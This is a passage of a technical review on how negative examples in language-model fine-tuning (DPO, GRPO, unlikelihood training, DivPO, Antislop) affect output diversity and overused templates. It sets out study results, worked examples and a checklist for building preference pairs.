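The entropy results did replicate. Entropy fell quickly when the model trained on right answers alone and stayed higher when it trained on wrong answers alone. Tang and colleagues also came closer than Zhu and colleagues to measuring templates. At each point in training, they counted the word sequences in the model's new answers that had appeared in its earlier right answers. Positive-only training reused the most, DAPO came next and negative-only training reused the least. The order was reversed for sequences the model had never produced before. Some of this reuse is unavoidable in mathematics, because correct solutions share formulas and standard phrases.

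Tang and colleagues also tested how the effect of negative examples depends on token probability. They multiplied the updates by 5 or 0.2 for the 20% of tokens with the highest or lowest probability. In wrong answers, stronger penalties on likely tokens raised entropy, while stronger penalties on unlikely tokens lowered it. In right answers, stronger rewards for likely tokens lowered entropy, while stronger rewards for unlikely tokens raised it. These effects, observed over full training runs, match what the four-token arithmetic predicts.

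The best relative weight of right and wrong answers differed between experiments. Tang and colleagues got their best validation results when wrong answers had twice the weight of right ones, whereas Zhu and colleagues gave wrong answers ten times the weight. Only the ratio seemed to matter, since doubling the weight on right answers had about the same effect as halving the weight on wrong ones.

Positive-only training can also fail with a fixed dataset. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) drew 32 answers to each of 2,069 maths questions from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. About 78% of the answers were right. SFT on the right answers alone lowered the model's score on the 2024 AIME by 7.5 points. DPO and several other methods that also used the wrong answers all did better than SFT on the paper's maths and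 coding tests. The comparison covers only accuracy, but it fits the view that a model gains little from training on answers it can already produce.

### How negatives act within DPO, PPO and GRPO

Training on wrong answers alone doesn't show how negative updates behave when positive updates accompany them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separate the two with a method called endpoint probing. They finish training, give the final model a set of held-out prompts and record its answers, which they call endpoints. They then return to each earlier checkpoint and measure whether the next update would make those answers more or less likely. The score is

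δ = ∇L_end · ∇L

where ∇L_end is the gradient of the loss on the endpoints and ∇L is the gradient of the training loss. A positive score means that a small training step moves the model toward its eventual answers. Because gradients add, the score splits exactly into a share from positive updates and a share from negative updates. At the checkpoints they tested, the scores agreed almost perfectly with the change in endpoint loss after a real step.

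Any run that moves steadily in one direction will have a positive total, because it moves toward the place where it ends, so the split between positive and negative examples is more informative. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. On held-out prompts from the same dataset, the chosen answers accounted for most of the movement toward the endpoints throughout training, and the rejected answers did not clearly move the model toward them. On prompts from a different dataset, HH-RLHF, the chosen answers at first moved the model toward its eventual responses while the rejected answers held it back, but these roles later reversed. In Qwen3-1.7B, negative updates also began to move the model toward the endpoints only late in training.

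Updates that hold the model back can be useful. When Wang and colleagues removed the negative updates from the early phase, or the positive updates from the late phase, the models won fewer comparisons. They also designed a version of DPO that starts with only the chosen answers and gradually shifts to only the rejected ones. Averaged over three random seeds, it beat ordinary DPO for every model they tested. The schedule adds settings to tune, which may account for part of the gain.

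With PPO and GRPO, by contrast, positive updates consistently moved the model toward its eventual answers, negative updates moved it away, and the two nearly cancelled. Wang and colleagues conclude that positive updates reinforce what has worked so far, while negative updates counteract this by keeping alternatives available. This agrees with the entropy results of Zhu and colleagues, but seems to conflict with the example of A, B and C, in which both kinds of update move the model the same way on average.

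One possible reason is that making an answer more likely also makes other text in the same style more likely, including the final answers, and making it less likely has the reverse effect, regardless of the answer's quality. A developer could check this by repeating the probe with randomly assigned rewards. If the same opposition appeared, it would provide little evidence about exploration.

The method is also limited as a measure of variety, because each endpoint is a single greedy answer. A model can score high whether it gives only that answer or gives it among many. It would be more informative to sample several endpoints per prompt and check whether an update favours all of them or only one.

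### Near misses and obvious mistakes

Wrong answers often contain much that is right. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues made two SFT datasets from DeepSeek-R1's answers to the same 19,000 problems, one of only right answers and one of only wrong ones. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on each. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained on right answers scored 52.8% and the one trained on wrong answers 41.7%, while Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 10.0%. Most of the benefit came from the style of reasoning, including self-checking and self-correction, which the right and wrong answers shared.

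A negative update on a whole wrong answer penalises its correct steps too. Yang and colleagues had two other models mark each step of the wrong answers as correct or incorrect, then reduced or reversed the penalty on the correct steps. Their method scored higher on the maths and coding tests than training with ordinary penalties. *Recycling Failures* (2026) suggests a way to measure how often the problem arises, by counting the failed answers that were correct until the last one, two or three steps.

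Near misses, or plausible wrong answers, can make better negative examples than obvious mistakes. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one part of a model on correct answers and another on incorrect ones, then ranked candidate answers by the difference between the two likelihoods. The part trained on correct answers hardly lowered the likelihood of near misses, and most of the ability to reject them came from the part trained on incorrect answers. Both parts learned by raising probabilities, so the result doesn't show how a model reacts to penalties.

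Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested near misses as rejected answers in DPO. To generate them, they trained a separate model with a reversed reward that favoured wrong final answers reached by coherent, well-formatted reasoning. They compared these with wrong answers from ordinary sampling. A reward model scored the near misses close to correct solutions, and most of the ordinary wrong answers well below zero. The next table gives some of the results, in percent, for models that had already gone through reinforcement learning.

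| Model and test | Before DPO | Ordinary wrong answers | Plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 77.4 | 77.2 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AMC | 50.5 | 51.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 69.2 | 63.4 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 49.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC (science questions) | 69.8 | 78.5 | 69.0 |

Across three models and seven tests, DPO with plausible negatives scored higher than DPO with ordinary ones in 18 of 21 comparisons. It scored higher than skipping DPO in only 14, and several of those differences are under a point. The evidence is stronger that poorly chosen negatives can lower scores. With ordinary wrong answers as negatives, the smallest model lost almost 6 points on MATH500 and 11 on a set of graduate-level science questions.

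Di and colleagues did not measure variety or how likely the model being trained was to write the rejected answers. A reward model can rate an answer as plausible even when the model being trained would almost never write it, particularly if the answer came from another model. Squeezing depends on that likelihood, so plausible negatives may still reduce variety. Recording the log-probability of both sets of rejected answers before DPO would show whether plausible answers help because they are harder to tell from correct ones or because the model was more likely to write them.

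### Open-ended answers

No program can sort good poems, apologies or advice from bad. A labeller or a reward model has to do it, and any biases they have will affect the sorting. The results from mathematics may therefore not apply to these kinds of writing.

In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) also trained on positive and negative answers separately, using open-ended medical questions in Chinese. They drew four answers per question from Qwen3-8B and counted an answer as positive if its reward was at least the average of the four. The reward combined correct formatting, two measures of similarity to a reference answer and a model judge's rating of the reasoning. As in mathematics, entropy fell quickly with positive answers alone and stayed higher with negative answers alone. Answers also became shorter with positive-only training and longer with negative-only training. The loss may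 partly explain these length changes, because it averages over the tokens in each answer and so pushes each token's probability up or down more when the answer is short.

On general medical questions, the judge scored answer quality at 0.78 out of 1 for positive-only training, 0.65 for GRPO and 0.54 for negative-only training. On urology questions, the gap between positive-only and negative-only training was much smaller, 0.74 against 0.70. The earlier result that a model can improve just by learning to avoid mistakes may depend on tasks where most answers without those mistakes are right, whereas an answer about back pain can avoid every error on a list and still be unhelpful.

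Zeng and colleagues conclude that negative answers increase diversity because negative-only training produced answers more similar to the reference answers. Similarity to one reference measures quality rather than variety, so their best-of-8 results are more direct evidence. On urology questions, taking the best of eight samples raised a word-overlap score from 0.293 to 0.327 for the positive-only model and from 0.327 to 0.361 for the negative-only model. Both gained 0.034, so by this measure the negative-only model's extra entropy did not make repeated sampling more useful. Zeng and colleagues also recommend giving negative answers five times the weight of positive ones, a ratio that did well on the urology questions but was not clearly the best on the general ones.

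Direct comparisons of chosen-only SFT with DPO on open-ended text are even scarcer. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) added DPO after SFT on a sonnet-writing task, using three sets of 65 to 325 preference pairs. The score for character overlap with reference sonnets rose by at most 0.28 points, from about 41.5. The study didn't measure variety, so it shows only that DPO did little for small models with little data. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes at least part of the lack of diversity in current models' responses to existing preference methods, but a drop in variety after such training could come from the rejected answers, the chosen ones, or both.

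A fairly small experiment could separate them. A developer would start from one SFT checkpoint and one set of prompts with chosen answers, then train four models:

- SFT on the chosen answers alone.
- DPO with rejected answers that the checkpoint often produces.
- DPO with rejected answers of similar quality that it almost never produces.
- DPO with the rejected answer's term removed from the gradient, which keeps the weighting of DPO but applies only the positive updates.

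The comparison should use checkpoints at which readers rate the four models' answers as equally good, because a model that has barely changed will keep its variety regardless of its training data. If the likelihood of the rejected answers matters as much for prose as it seems to for mathematics, the second model should keep more per-prompt variety than the third. Comparing both with the fourth would show whether either set of rejected answers was better than none.

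## Building negative examples that target templates

In most preference datasets, the rejected answers are wrong, unhelpful or badly written. A developer who wants to stop a model from using a template can use templated answers as the rejected examples. Overused phrases are promising targets because lowering their probability spreads it over the alternatives. Researchers have tried this since 2019, and their methods differ a good deal in how much they damage the rest of the model's writing.

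### Dialogue systems that answered "I don't know"

Early neural dialogue systems gave the same few safe replies to almost everything. "I don't know" is an acceptable answer to many questions, so it recurs throughout the training data, while a specific answer may appear only once. In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) trained small models on three collections of conversations. On Switchboard, a set of transcribed telephone calls, the model gave its most frequent reply to 37.4% of test prompts.

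Negative training takes a trained model through the training data again. The model answers each prompt, and a program counts how often it has given exactly that reply over roughly the last 12,900 prompts. Whenever the reply's share is above a threshold, such as 1%, the model gets a negative update on its own reply and a positive update on the human reply to the same prompt. The negative examples are therefore on-policy and include only replies that the model gives often.

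With a 1% threshold, the share of the most frequent reply on Switchboard fell from 37.4% to 9.8%, close to the 10.0% for human replies. The entropy of the three-word sequences in the replies rose from 2.42 to 6.03, but it was 9.65 for the human replies, so the model's wording was still far less varied than people's. If the entropies use natural logarithms, the effective number of three-word sequences rose from 11 to about 416, compared with about 15,500 for the human replies.

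Raters who compared single replies preferred the retrained model's reply in 36.4% of the Switchboard comparisons and the original model's in 18.3%, and rated the rest as ties. But the retrained model's replies were not always relevant. The original model generated "i don't know" in response to "now these are long haired", while the retrained model generated "i've been in a very very good shape".

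### Scaling the penalty

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, worked on repetition within a single text. When their baseline model continued a passage with greedy decoding, 43% of its word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Their loss, known as unlikelihood, adds a penalty for each unwanted token c:

−log(1 − p(c))

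The resulting logit changes equal those of an ordinary negative update on c, multiplied by p(c) / (1 − p(c)). This multiplier is 1.5 for a token with a probability of 60% and about 0.01 for one with a probability of 1%. Penalising an already unlikely token therefore has almost no effect, which limits squeezing.

The simpler version of the method penalizes every token that occurred earlier in the training text, except the correct next token. The other version has the model write a continuation and penalizes only the tokens in repeated sequences. Fine-tuning with this second version greatly reduced repetition in fewer than 1,500 updates.

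A template recurs across texts, so finding one requires counts over many outputs. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, kept a running count of the words in a dialogue model's replies. They penalised each word that the model used more often than people did, with the weight

weight = p_model · log(p_model / p_human)

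where the two probabilities are the word's frequencies in model and human text. The weight falls to zero when the frequencies match, so training aims for the human rate instead of a ban. With a suitable setting, the method cut the overuse of common words by 9 percentage points, to the human level, and raised the share of rare words by 3 points.

This weighting barely penalizes rare but conspicuous words. If a word makes up 3% of the model's text and 1% of human text, its weight is 0.033. If both frequencies were a thousand times lower, the ratio would be the same but the weight would be a thousand times smaller. Dropping the first factor would fix this, but it would make the penalties for words with few occurrences noisy.

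### Replies that are generic but not frequent

Counting identical replies misses variants such as "Well, I don't know" and stock replies with nonsense attached. Li, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, retrained models with the two earlier dialogue methods and got replies like "That's fine. Your mind and address number. number." Such a reply is unique as a whole, so its frequency never reaches the threshold.

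Their alternative starts by measuring how many different prompts each reply r in the training data answers:

H(r) = −Σ p(q | r) log p(q | r)

The sum covers the prompts q that received the reply, and p(q | r) is the share of the reply's uses that came from prompt q. A reply used for only one prompt scores 0, and a reply spread evenly over 1,000 prompts scores log 1,000. Li, Feng and colleagues trained a "negative teacher" on the half of the data with the highest scores, so that it would produce a plausible generic reply to any prompt. They then trained the main model on all the data, with an unlikelihood penalty on each token proportional to the teacher's probability for it. Further penalties pushed the two models' internal representations apart.

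The table gives results on DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations. BLEU-4 measures overlap with the human replies.

| Training | Distinct-2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No negative examples | 0.031 | 0.395 |
| Negative training on frequent replies | 0.029 | 0.183 |
| Unlikelihood on frequent words | 0.032 | 0.187 |
| Negative distillation | 0.068 | 0.388 |

The distinct-2 scores understate the variety of the two earlier methods because those methods produced long replies, but both did lose fluency. Annotators found negative distillation more fluent than negative training in 91% of comparisons and less fluent in under 1%. Raters in He and Glass's study had liked the output of negative training, so its results seem to depend heavily on the model and settings.

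Li, Feng and colleagues also tried using generic replies drawn at random from the data as negative examples, whether or not they suited the prompt. Distinct-2 fell to 0.011, about a third of the score without negative examples. Squeezing does not obviously explain the drop, because unlikelihood training barely penalises unlikely tokens, but the result is a strong reason not to use one list of bad answers for every prompt. The method's gains also came partly from a penalty on the hidden states, one set of internal representations. Without that penalty, distinct-2 was only 0.037.

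### Choosing rare good answers over common poor ones

A chat model's most common answer is often a good one, unlike "I don't know", so penalising answers only because they are common could lower quality. *Diverse Preference Optimization*, published in January 2025, introduces DivPO, a method that selects preference pairs by both quality and rarity. DivPO samples a pool of answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. It uses the rarest high-scoring answer as the chosen example and the most common low-scoring answer as the rejected one, then trains with the ordinary DPO loss.

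Suppose a model names the bakery in the disused railway station 100 times and produces six different names.

| Answer | Reward | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Crumb | 9.0 | 46% |
| Signal & Rye | 8.0 | 3% |
| The Dough Depot | 7.5 | 12% |
| Loaf Junction | 5.0 | 8% |
| Station Bakery | 3.0 | 29% |
| Bread Train Shop | 1.0 | 2% |

A setting ρ determines how close an answer's score must be to the best score to be a candidate for chosen, or to the worst score to be a candidate for rejected. The scores here span 8 points, so ρ = 25% allows a gap of up to 2 points. DivPO chooses "Signal & Rye" and rejects "Station Bakery". Developers often pair the best and worst answers for DPO, which here would mean choosing "Platform Crumb" and rejecting "Bread Train Shop".

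The table shows the effect of each pair, assuming every name is a single option and one step raises the chosen name's logit by 1 and lowers the rejected name's by 1. The last row adds a pair that DivPO would not select here.

| Pair | Platform Crumb | Signal & Rye | Station Bakery | Effective number of names | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 3% | 29% | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Platform Crumb over Bread Train Shop | 70% | 2% | 16% | 2.6 | 7.7 |
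| Signal & Rye over Station Bakery | 53% | 9% | 12% | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Signal & Rye over Platform Crumb | 22% | 11% | 38% | 4.8 | 5.7 |

The best-against-worst pair raises quality and reduces variety. DivPO's pair raises quality almost as much and slightly increases variety, but "Platform Crumb" becomes even more common because it scores too well for DivPO to reject. Rejecting "Platform Crumb" directly gives the most variety, but much of the freed probability goes to a poor name. If the template is a good answer, a developer therefore needs pairs that reject it in favour of equally good answers, and pairs that make poor answers less likely.

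The first DivPO experiment used such a mixture. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. Every correctly formatted answer had the same reward, so any of them could be chosen or rejected, and additional pairs contrasted correct formatting with faulty formatting. The original model named more than 10% of its people Astrid. After on-policy training, the average share of unique values among valid answers was 8.5% with DPO and 54.1% with DivPO, which was 30.1 percentage points higher than with the original model.

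In the second experiment, models listed five words for a story with a given title. Across 16 lists, DivPO with ρ = 30% produced an average of 54.3 different words, 74.6% more than DPO's 31.1. This score covers only the word lists, although the paper's abstract describes the result as an increase in story diversity at similar win rates. The win rate against the original model was 67.7% for DivPO and 83.5% for DPO. At ρ = 10%, DivPO had a win rate of 84.1%, but the number of different words rose by only 10%.

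The original Llama model wrote a one-paragraph story from each list, and the stories from DivPO's lists contained 15% more different words than those from DPO's. The paper prints four stories from each method for the title "The City of Lost Sounds". All four from DPO's lists and three from DivPO's open with "In the City of Lost Sounds". Training the list-writing model could not remove that opening, because another model wrote the stories. Even if DivPO trained the story-writing model, a phrase that opens every answer in the pool would be in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so the model would not learn to avoid it from any pair.

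### Building a pair around one token

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, create the missing alternative by interrupting the model when it starts an overused phrase. They first generate 2,000 stories and rank words and short phrases by how much more frequent they are than in human text. In stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as frequent, and "heart hammered ribs" (with small words removed) was about 1,200 times as frequent. One run banned 1,000 words, 500 two-word phrases and 500 three-word phrases.

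The model then writes new stories while a program watches for banned patterns. When one appears in full, the program returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again from the plausible alternatives. Each interruption supplies a training example with these parts:

- The prompt and the story so far, for example up to "Once upon a time, Princess".
- One rejected token, the start of the banned pattern, such as "Elara".
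- Several chosen tokens that the model also found plausible, such as "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

The rejected token comes from the model's own sample, so the model usually gives it a fairly high probability, and the chosen tokens fit the same sentence. Using several chosen tokens makes it less likely that one new name becomes the default. Paech and colleagues discard examples with fewer than four chosen tokens and remove some of the examples for the most common patterns, which would otherwise dominate the data.

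They train on these examples with a loss called final token preference optimisation (FTPO), which has three parts. For each chosen token c, let Δ_c be its logit minus the rejected token's logit, and let m be the lead it should reach. The preference part is

Σ w_c · log(1 + exp(m − Δ_c)) / Σ w_c

The weight w_c is (m − Δ_c)/m, limited to the range from 0 to 1, so a chosen token has zero weight once it leads by m or more. The default m is 2, and a lead of 2 means the chosen token is about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one.

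The other two parts keep the logits close to those of the reference model. With d_j as the change in token j's logit, they are

- for the chosen and rejected tokens, the average of max(|d_j| − τ, 0)²
- for every other token in the vocabulary, the average of d_j²

The first penalty lets the logits of the tokens in the example move freely within a distance τ, set to 0.5, and is mild beyond that. The second penalises any change in the logits of all other tokens, with eight times the weight. Paech and colleagues penalise changes in logits because moving probability from "Elara" to "Nadia" also changes the probabilities of unrelated words, and a KL penalty would push those words' logits to compensate.

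DPO has no comparable stopping point. At β = 0.1, after the odds of the chosen token over the rejected one have grown by a factor of 7.4, DPO's gradient weight is still about 90% of its initial value.

### The same pairs under different losses

Paech and colleagues trained Gemma on the same examples with FTPO and with DPO at β = 0.1, although DPO uses only one chosen token from each example. GPT-5 scored the writing out of 100. The diversity score combines several measures of varied wording, adjusted for length, and is set to 100 for the original model. Suppression is how much less often banned patterns appear after training.

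| Loss and number of banned patterns | Writing quality | Diversity of wording | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.8 | 100 | 0% |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 68.9 | 101 | 92% |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 67.3 | 98 | 90% |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 67.5 | 95 | 83% |
| DPO, 2,000 | 63.0 | 91 | 82% |
| DPO, 4,000 | 58.2 | 82 | 81% |
| DPO, 8,000 | 54.6 | 74 | 81% |

FTPO suppressed 83% to 92% of the patterns, and its writing score never fell by more than 1%. DPO suppressed 81% to 82%, and its writing score fell by about 5 to 13 points (the paper's text gives 6 to 15). On stories of about 30,000 tokens, DPO's quality score fell from 51.3 to between 26.9 and 36.6. FTPO's scores stayed much closer to the original, but the FTPO model with 2,000 patterns still lost almost 4 points.

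The settings probably put DPO at a disadvantage. Both runs stopped when the chosen token was winning in 85% of the examples, but in a separate test with 1,000 patterns, the DPO-trained model's writing got much worse once that share passed about 40%. Raising DPO's β to 1 kept the quality loss below 1% and still suppressed 74.7% of the patterns, compared with 94.4% for FTPO on the same data. A well-tuned DPO run would therefore trail FTPO mainly in how many patterns it suppresses.

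Changing only the settings of FTPO gives cleaner evidence that the loss matters, because the method and the data stay the same.

| FTPO setting | Writing quality | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 67.9 | 85% |
| Required lead raised from 2 to 16 | 19.6 | 98% |
| No penalty on moving the chosen and rejected tokens | 39.7 | 95% |
| Eight times the default penalty on moving them | 69.7 | 56% |

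With the required lead at 16, the model's output degraded to single repeated words. A developer who looked only at suppression would have picked this version.

Model judges produced all these quality scores, and the diversity score measures only wording, so neither shows whether the plots became more varied. FTPO also worked less well on Llama 3.3 70B, where training was less stable. Paech and colleagues trained only that model's output layer, and suppression reached 66%.

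### How targeted negatives can fail

Penalising one habit may make another more common. Li, Roller and colleagues trained a model that answered using Wikipedia passages, and penalised it for copying from the conversation and the passages. The share of copied word sequences fell from 44% to 23%, but repetition within replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. Penalising both copying and repetition reduced both. On another dataset, the penalty on copying also reduced repetition, so the side effect is hard to predict.

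*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) reports that token-level unlikelihood can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens, which may then become new repeats. The gradient given by Welleck and colleagues shows that when the unlikelihood and ordinary losses have equal weight and the unwanted token has a probability above 50%, the logits of all other tokens rise, whether or not they fit the sentence.

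The Antislop software can search again for overused patterns after the first ban, in case new ones have emerged. But in the published settings for the run with 2,000 patterns, the later search adds nothing to the list, and the suppression rates count only listed patterns, so they exclude any new ones. A comparison by Paech and colleagues offers some indirect reassurance. They grouped models and human authors by their most overused words and phrases, and the FTPO version of Gemma came closer to the human authors than any other model they tested.

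Paraphrased negatives may help prevent a model from replacing a suppressed sentence with a close variant. In a second experiment, He and Glass trained models not to produce 500 hostile sentences, then searched for prompts that would make the models likely to produce similar ones. For a model trained on technical-support chats, the search succeeded for 12.6% of these similar sentences before the training and 2% afterwards. When they added 2,000 machine-written paraphrases to the negatives, the search succeeded for none of them.

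Penalties can also lower the probability of words that merely occur next to the unwanted ones. In the "I don't know" experiment, every negative example ended with the token that marks the end of a reply. Training made that token so unlikely that the model produced long, ungrammatical replies. Removing the token's penalty made replies extremely short, so He and Glass kept a tenth of the penalty. For the hostile sentences, they exempted common words, so that a penalty on "i hate you" applied only to "hate". Quality also fell when they set the frequency threshold too low and penalised too many replies.

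Finally, an overused word may be the right one. A user who asks for an essay on tapestries needs the word "tapestry", even if the model puts it in every story. Antislop can apply a soft ban while the model is writing, which leaves a banned word available when it is much likelier than any alternative. In one example, "tapestry" has a probability of 99% and the next option 0.05%. The ban divides the probability of "tapestry" by 100, but the word is still about 20 times as likely as the next option, so the model uses it. At a somewhat stronger setting, soft bans removed about 90% of banned patterns from ordinary stories but still allowed them when the prompt included a request for them.

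Training on first tokens is less precise. "Voice barely above a whisper" starts with "voice", so the penalty also discourages "voice" in similar sentences that would have continued differently. The first token of a structure such as "It's not X, it's Y" may be an ordinary negation. The sampler removed this structure completely from one model's output, but Paech and colleagues don't report training a model to avoid it. Pairs of whole sentences, one with the structure and one without, may work better for such templates.

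### A checklist for building pairs

1. Search for overused patterns in fresh samples from the checkpoint that will go into training, on the kinds of prompts it will serve. Fiction and business letters have different templates. Keep only patterns that recur across several prompts, so that one story's hero doesn't end up on the list.
2. Read the list before using it, and remove technical terms, dialect and anything else that people use for good reason.
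3. Take each rejected example from the model's own answer to that prompt. Record its log-probability, token by token if possible, and leave out examples that the model was unlikely to write.
4. Match it with a chosen answer to the same prompt that lacks the template and is at least as good. If every sample contains the template, interrupt the model where the template begins and let it continue differently.
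5. Use several replacements for each template, and limit how often any one of them appears as the chosen answer. Include paraphrases of the template among the rejected examples.
6. Apply the penalty only to the tokens that form the template where the training method allows it. Check that end markers, punctuation and common words don't appear mainly on the rejected side.
7. Cap the number of pairs for each pattern, because the most common ones will otherwise crowd out the rest.
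8. Add ordinary quality pairs, so that poor answers don't absorb the probability that the template loses.
9. Add prompts that call for the pattern, with an answer that uses it as the chosen one.
10. Check the CHES scores of pairs that are nearly identical, because training on them can lower the probability of both answers.
11. Aim for the human frequency, not zero. Use a loss that stops pushing once the chosen answer has a modest lead, or save frequent checkpoints and stop early.
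12. Draw new samples after training and search for overused patterns again without the old list. Test requested uses of the banned patterns, measure variety of meaning for each prompt, and have people rate the answers. If a new favourite has appeared, build the next set of pairs from the new samples, since the old negatives may now be unlikely.

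## Judging whether lost variety is a fault

Before changing the SFT data, the objective or the preference pairs, a developer should check whether the lost variety was worth having. Training may have removed wrong answers, combined the content of several short answers into one long one, or removed good answers that users would have wanted. A diversity score can fall by the same amount in all three cases.

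### Several answers gathered into one

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 Chat, which was trained with SFT and RLHF. They used 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, many from online forums. They drew five answers to each question from each model, and five more from the base model after showing it three example answers. Their similarity score is the number of word stems two answers share, divided by the number that occur in either. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

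| | Base | Base with examples | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial questions: similarity | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Words per answer | 37 | 203 | 412 |
| Helpfulness | 2.21 | 4.00 | 4.78 |
| Open-ended questions: similarity | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Words per answer | 149 | 261 | 552 |
| Helpfulness | 3.08 | 4.34 | 4.94 |

The chat model's answers were two to three times as similar to one another as the base model's. Some of the increase may come from length, since longer answers on the same subject share more words. Length can't be the whole cause, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the controversial questions averaged only 98 words and had a similarity of 0.45.

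Lake and colleagues then looked for useful content that the chat model had dropped. They had GPT-4 rate how fully a chat answer covered each base-model answer to the same open-ended question. The base answers with the most uncovered content were mostly unhelpful, such as a block of computer data. On the controversial questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides. The chat model's answers therefore varied less from sample to sample, but each contained more views.

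This is good evidence that a fall in per-prompt diversity can be harmless for questions of information and opinion, but weaker evidence that nothing useful was lost. GPT-4 rated both coverage and helpfulness, so if it tends to rate chat-like answers as helpful, it would have given a good but unusual answer a lower score. The models were also small and are now old. The explanation doesn't extend to fiction, because a reader who wants five different stories can't get them from one story that combines five plots.

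### Counting only the good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety is useful only among answers of acceptable quality. To measure this without human judges, they took 108 programming problems and removed the goal of each, leaving only a description of the input. Any program that processed the input was acceptable. They drew 32 programs per problem, discarded those that crashed or returned nothing, and counted two programs as the same if they gave identical outputs on every test input. The score is

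effective semantic diversity = number of different working programs / 32

They also collected stories for 100 prompts. A model judge rated each story's quality and the similarity of pairs of stories, both from 0 to 1, and the score for a pair was

quality of story 1 × quality of story 2 × (1 − similarity)

The table compares preference-trained and SFT models from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Tülu families. Each figure is an effect size (the average difference divided by a standard deviation), and a positive figure means the preference-trained models scored higher.

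| | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Variety, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Variety, counting quality | +0.77 | +1.54 |

Preference training reduced variety on the usual kind of measure but increased it when the measure took quality into account. For programs, the increase came mainly from reinforcement learning. Comparing DPO with SFT gave an effect of 0.39, which could be due to chance. The reinforcement-learning comparison used three Tülu 3 models, which had also been trained with DPO.

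When Shypula and colleagues looked at working programs alone, they found more repetition from the preference-trained models than from the SFT models. An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose 16 of an SFT model's 32 programs work and 12 of those are different, while after preference training 28 work and 15 are different. The score, which is the share of all 32 programs that work and are different, rises from 38% to 47%, but the share of working programs that are different falls from 75% to 54%. A larger set naturally contains more repeats, so a fair comparison would take the same number of working programs from each model.

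The first figure matters to a user who wants as many usable programs as possible from 32 attempts. The second is more useful to a developer, who can see from it that training reduced the variety of good answers as well as removing bad ones. Karouzos and colleagues drew the same distinction when they separated the loss of errors from the loss of variety among correct answers.

The story score can rise even when variety falls sharply, so quality and variety need separate figures. If two stories have a quality of 0.5 each and a similarity of 0.4, the pair scores 0.15. If training raises both qualities to 0.9 and the similarity to 0.7, the pair scores 0.24, about 60% more, although the stories differ half as much.

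### Sameness within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that lost variety is a concern for creative requests. They collected about 26,000 real chatbot requests that have many acceptable answers, and tested 100 of them on more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. For the 25 models in the main results, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

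Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a page about wealth and self-help. If models from different companies give similar answers, a user can't recover much variety by switching between them.

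Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of 750 answers. Reward models' scores correlated less with the average human rating when the answers were of similar quality. The researchers conclude that reward models score some answers higher than others that people like equally. If so, some variety is lost without any gain in quality. But the test overstates the problem, because selecting answers with similar ratings leaves fewer differences to predict, which tends to lower the correlation even for an accurate reward model.

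The similarity figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* originally compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which is 0.1 to 0.2, but its current version describes this only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used a stricter baseline of pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. In the original data, 61% of pairs were above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The excess over this baseline is real, but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

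Counting ideas directly still shows strong concentration. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers included a river. Among the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. However, the models varied more on most of the other 11 topics in the study.

Neither study establishes how often people would choose the river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers, but suspected that models had written most of them. *Artificial Hivemind* also doesn't compare training stages, so it can't show how much of the sameness comes from preference training.

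### How much variety a task needs

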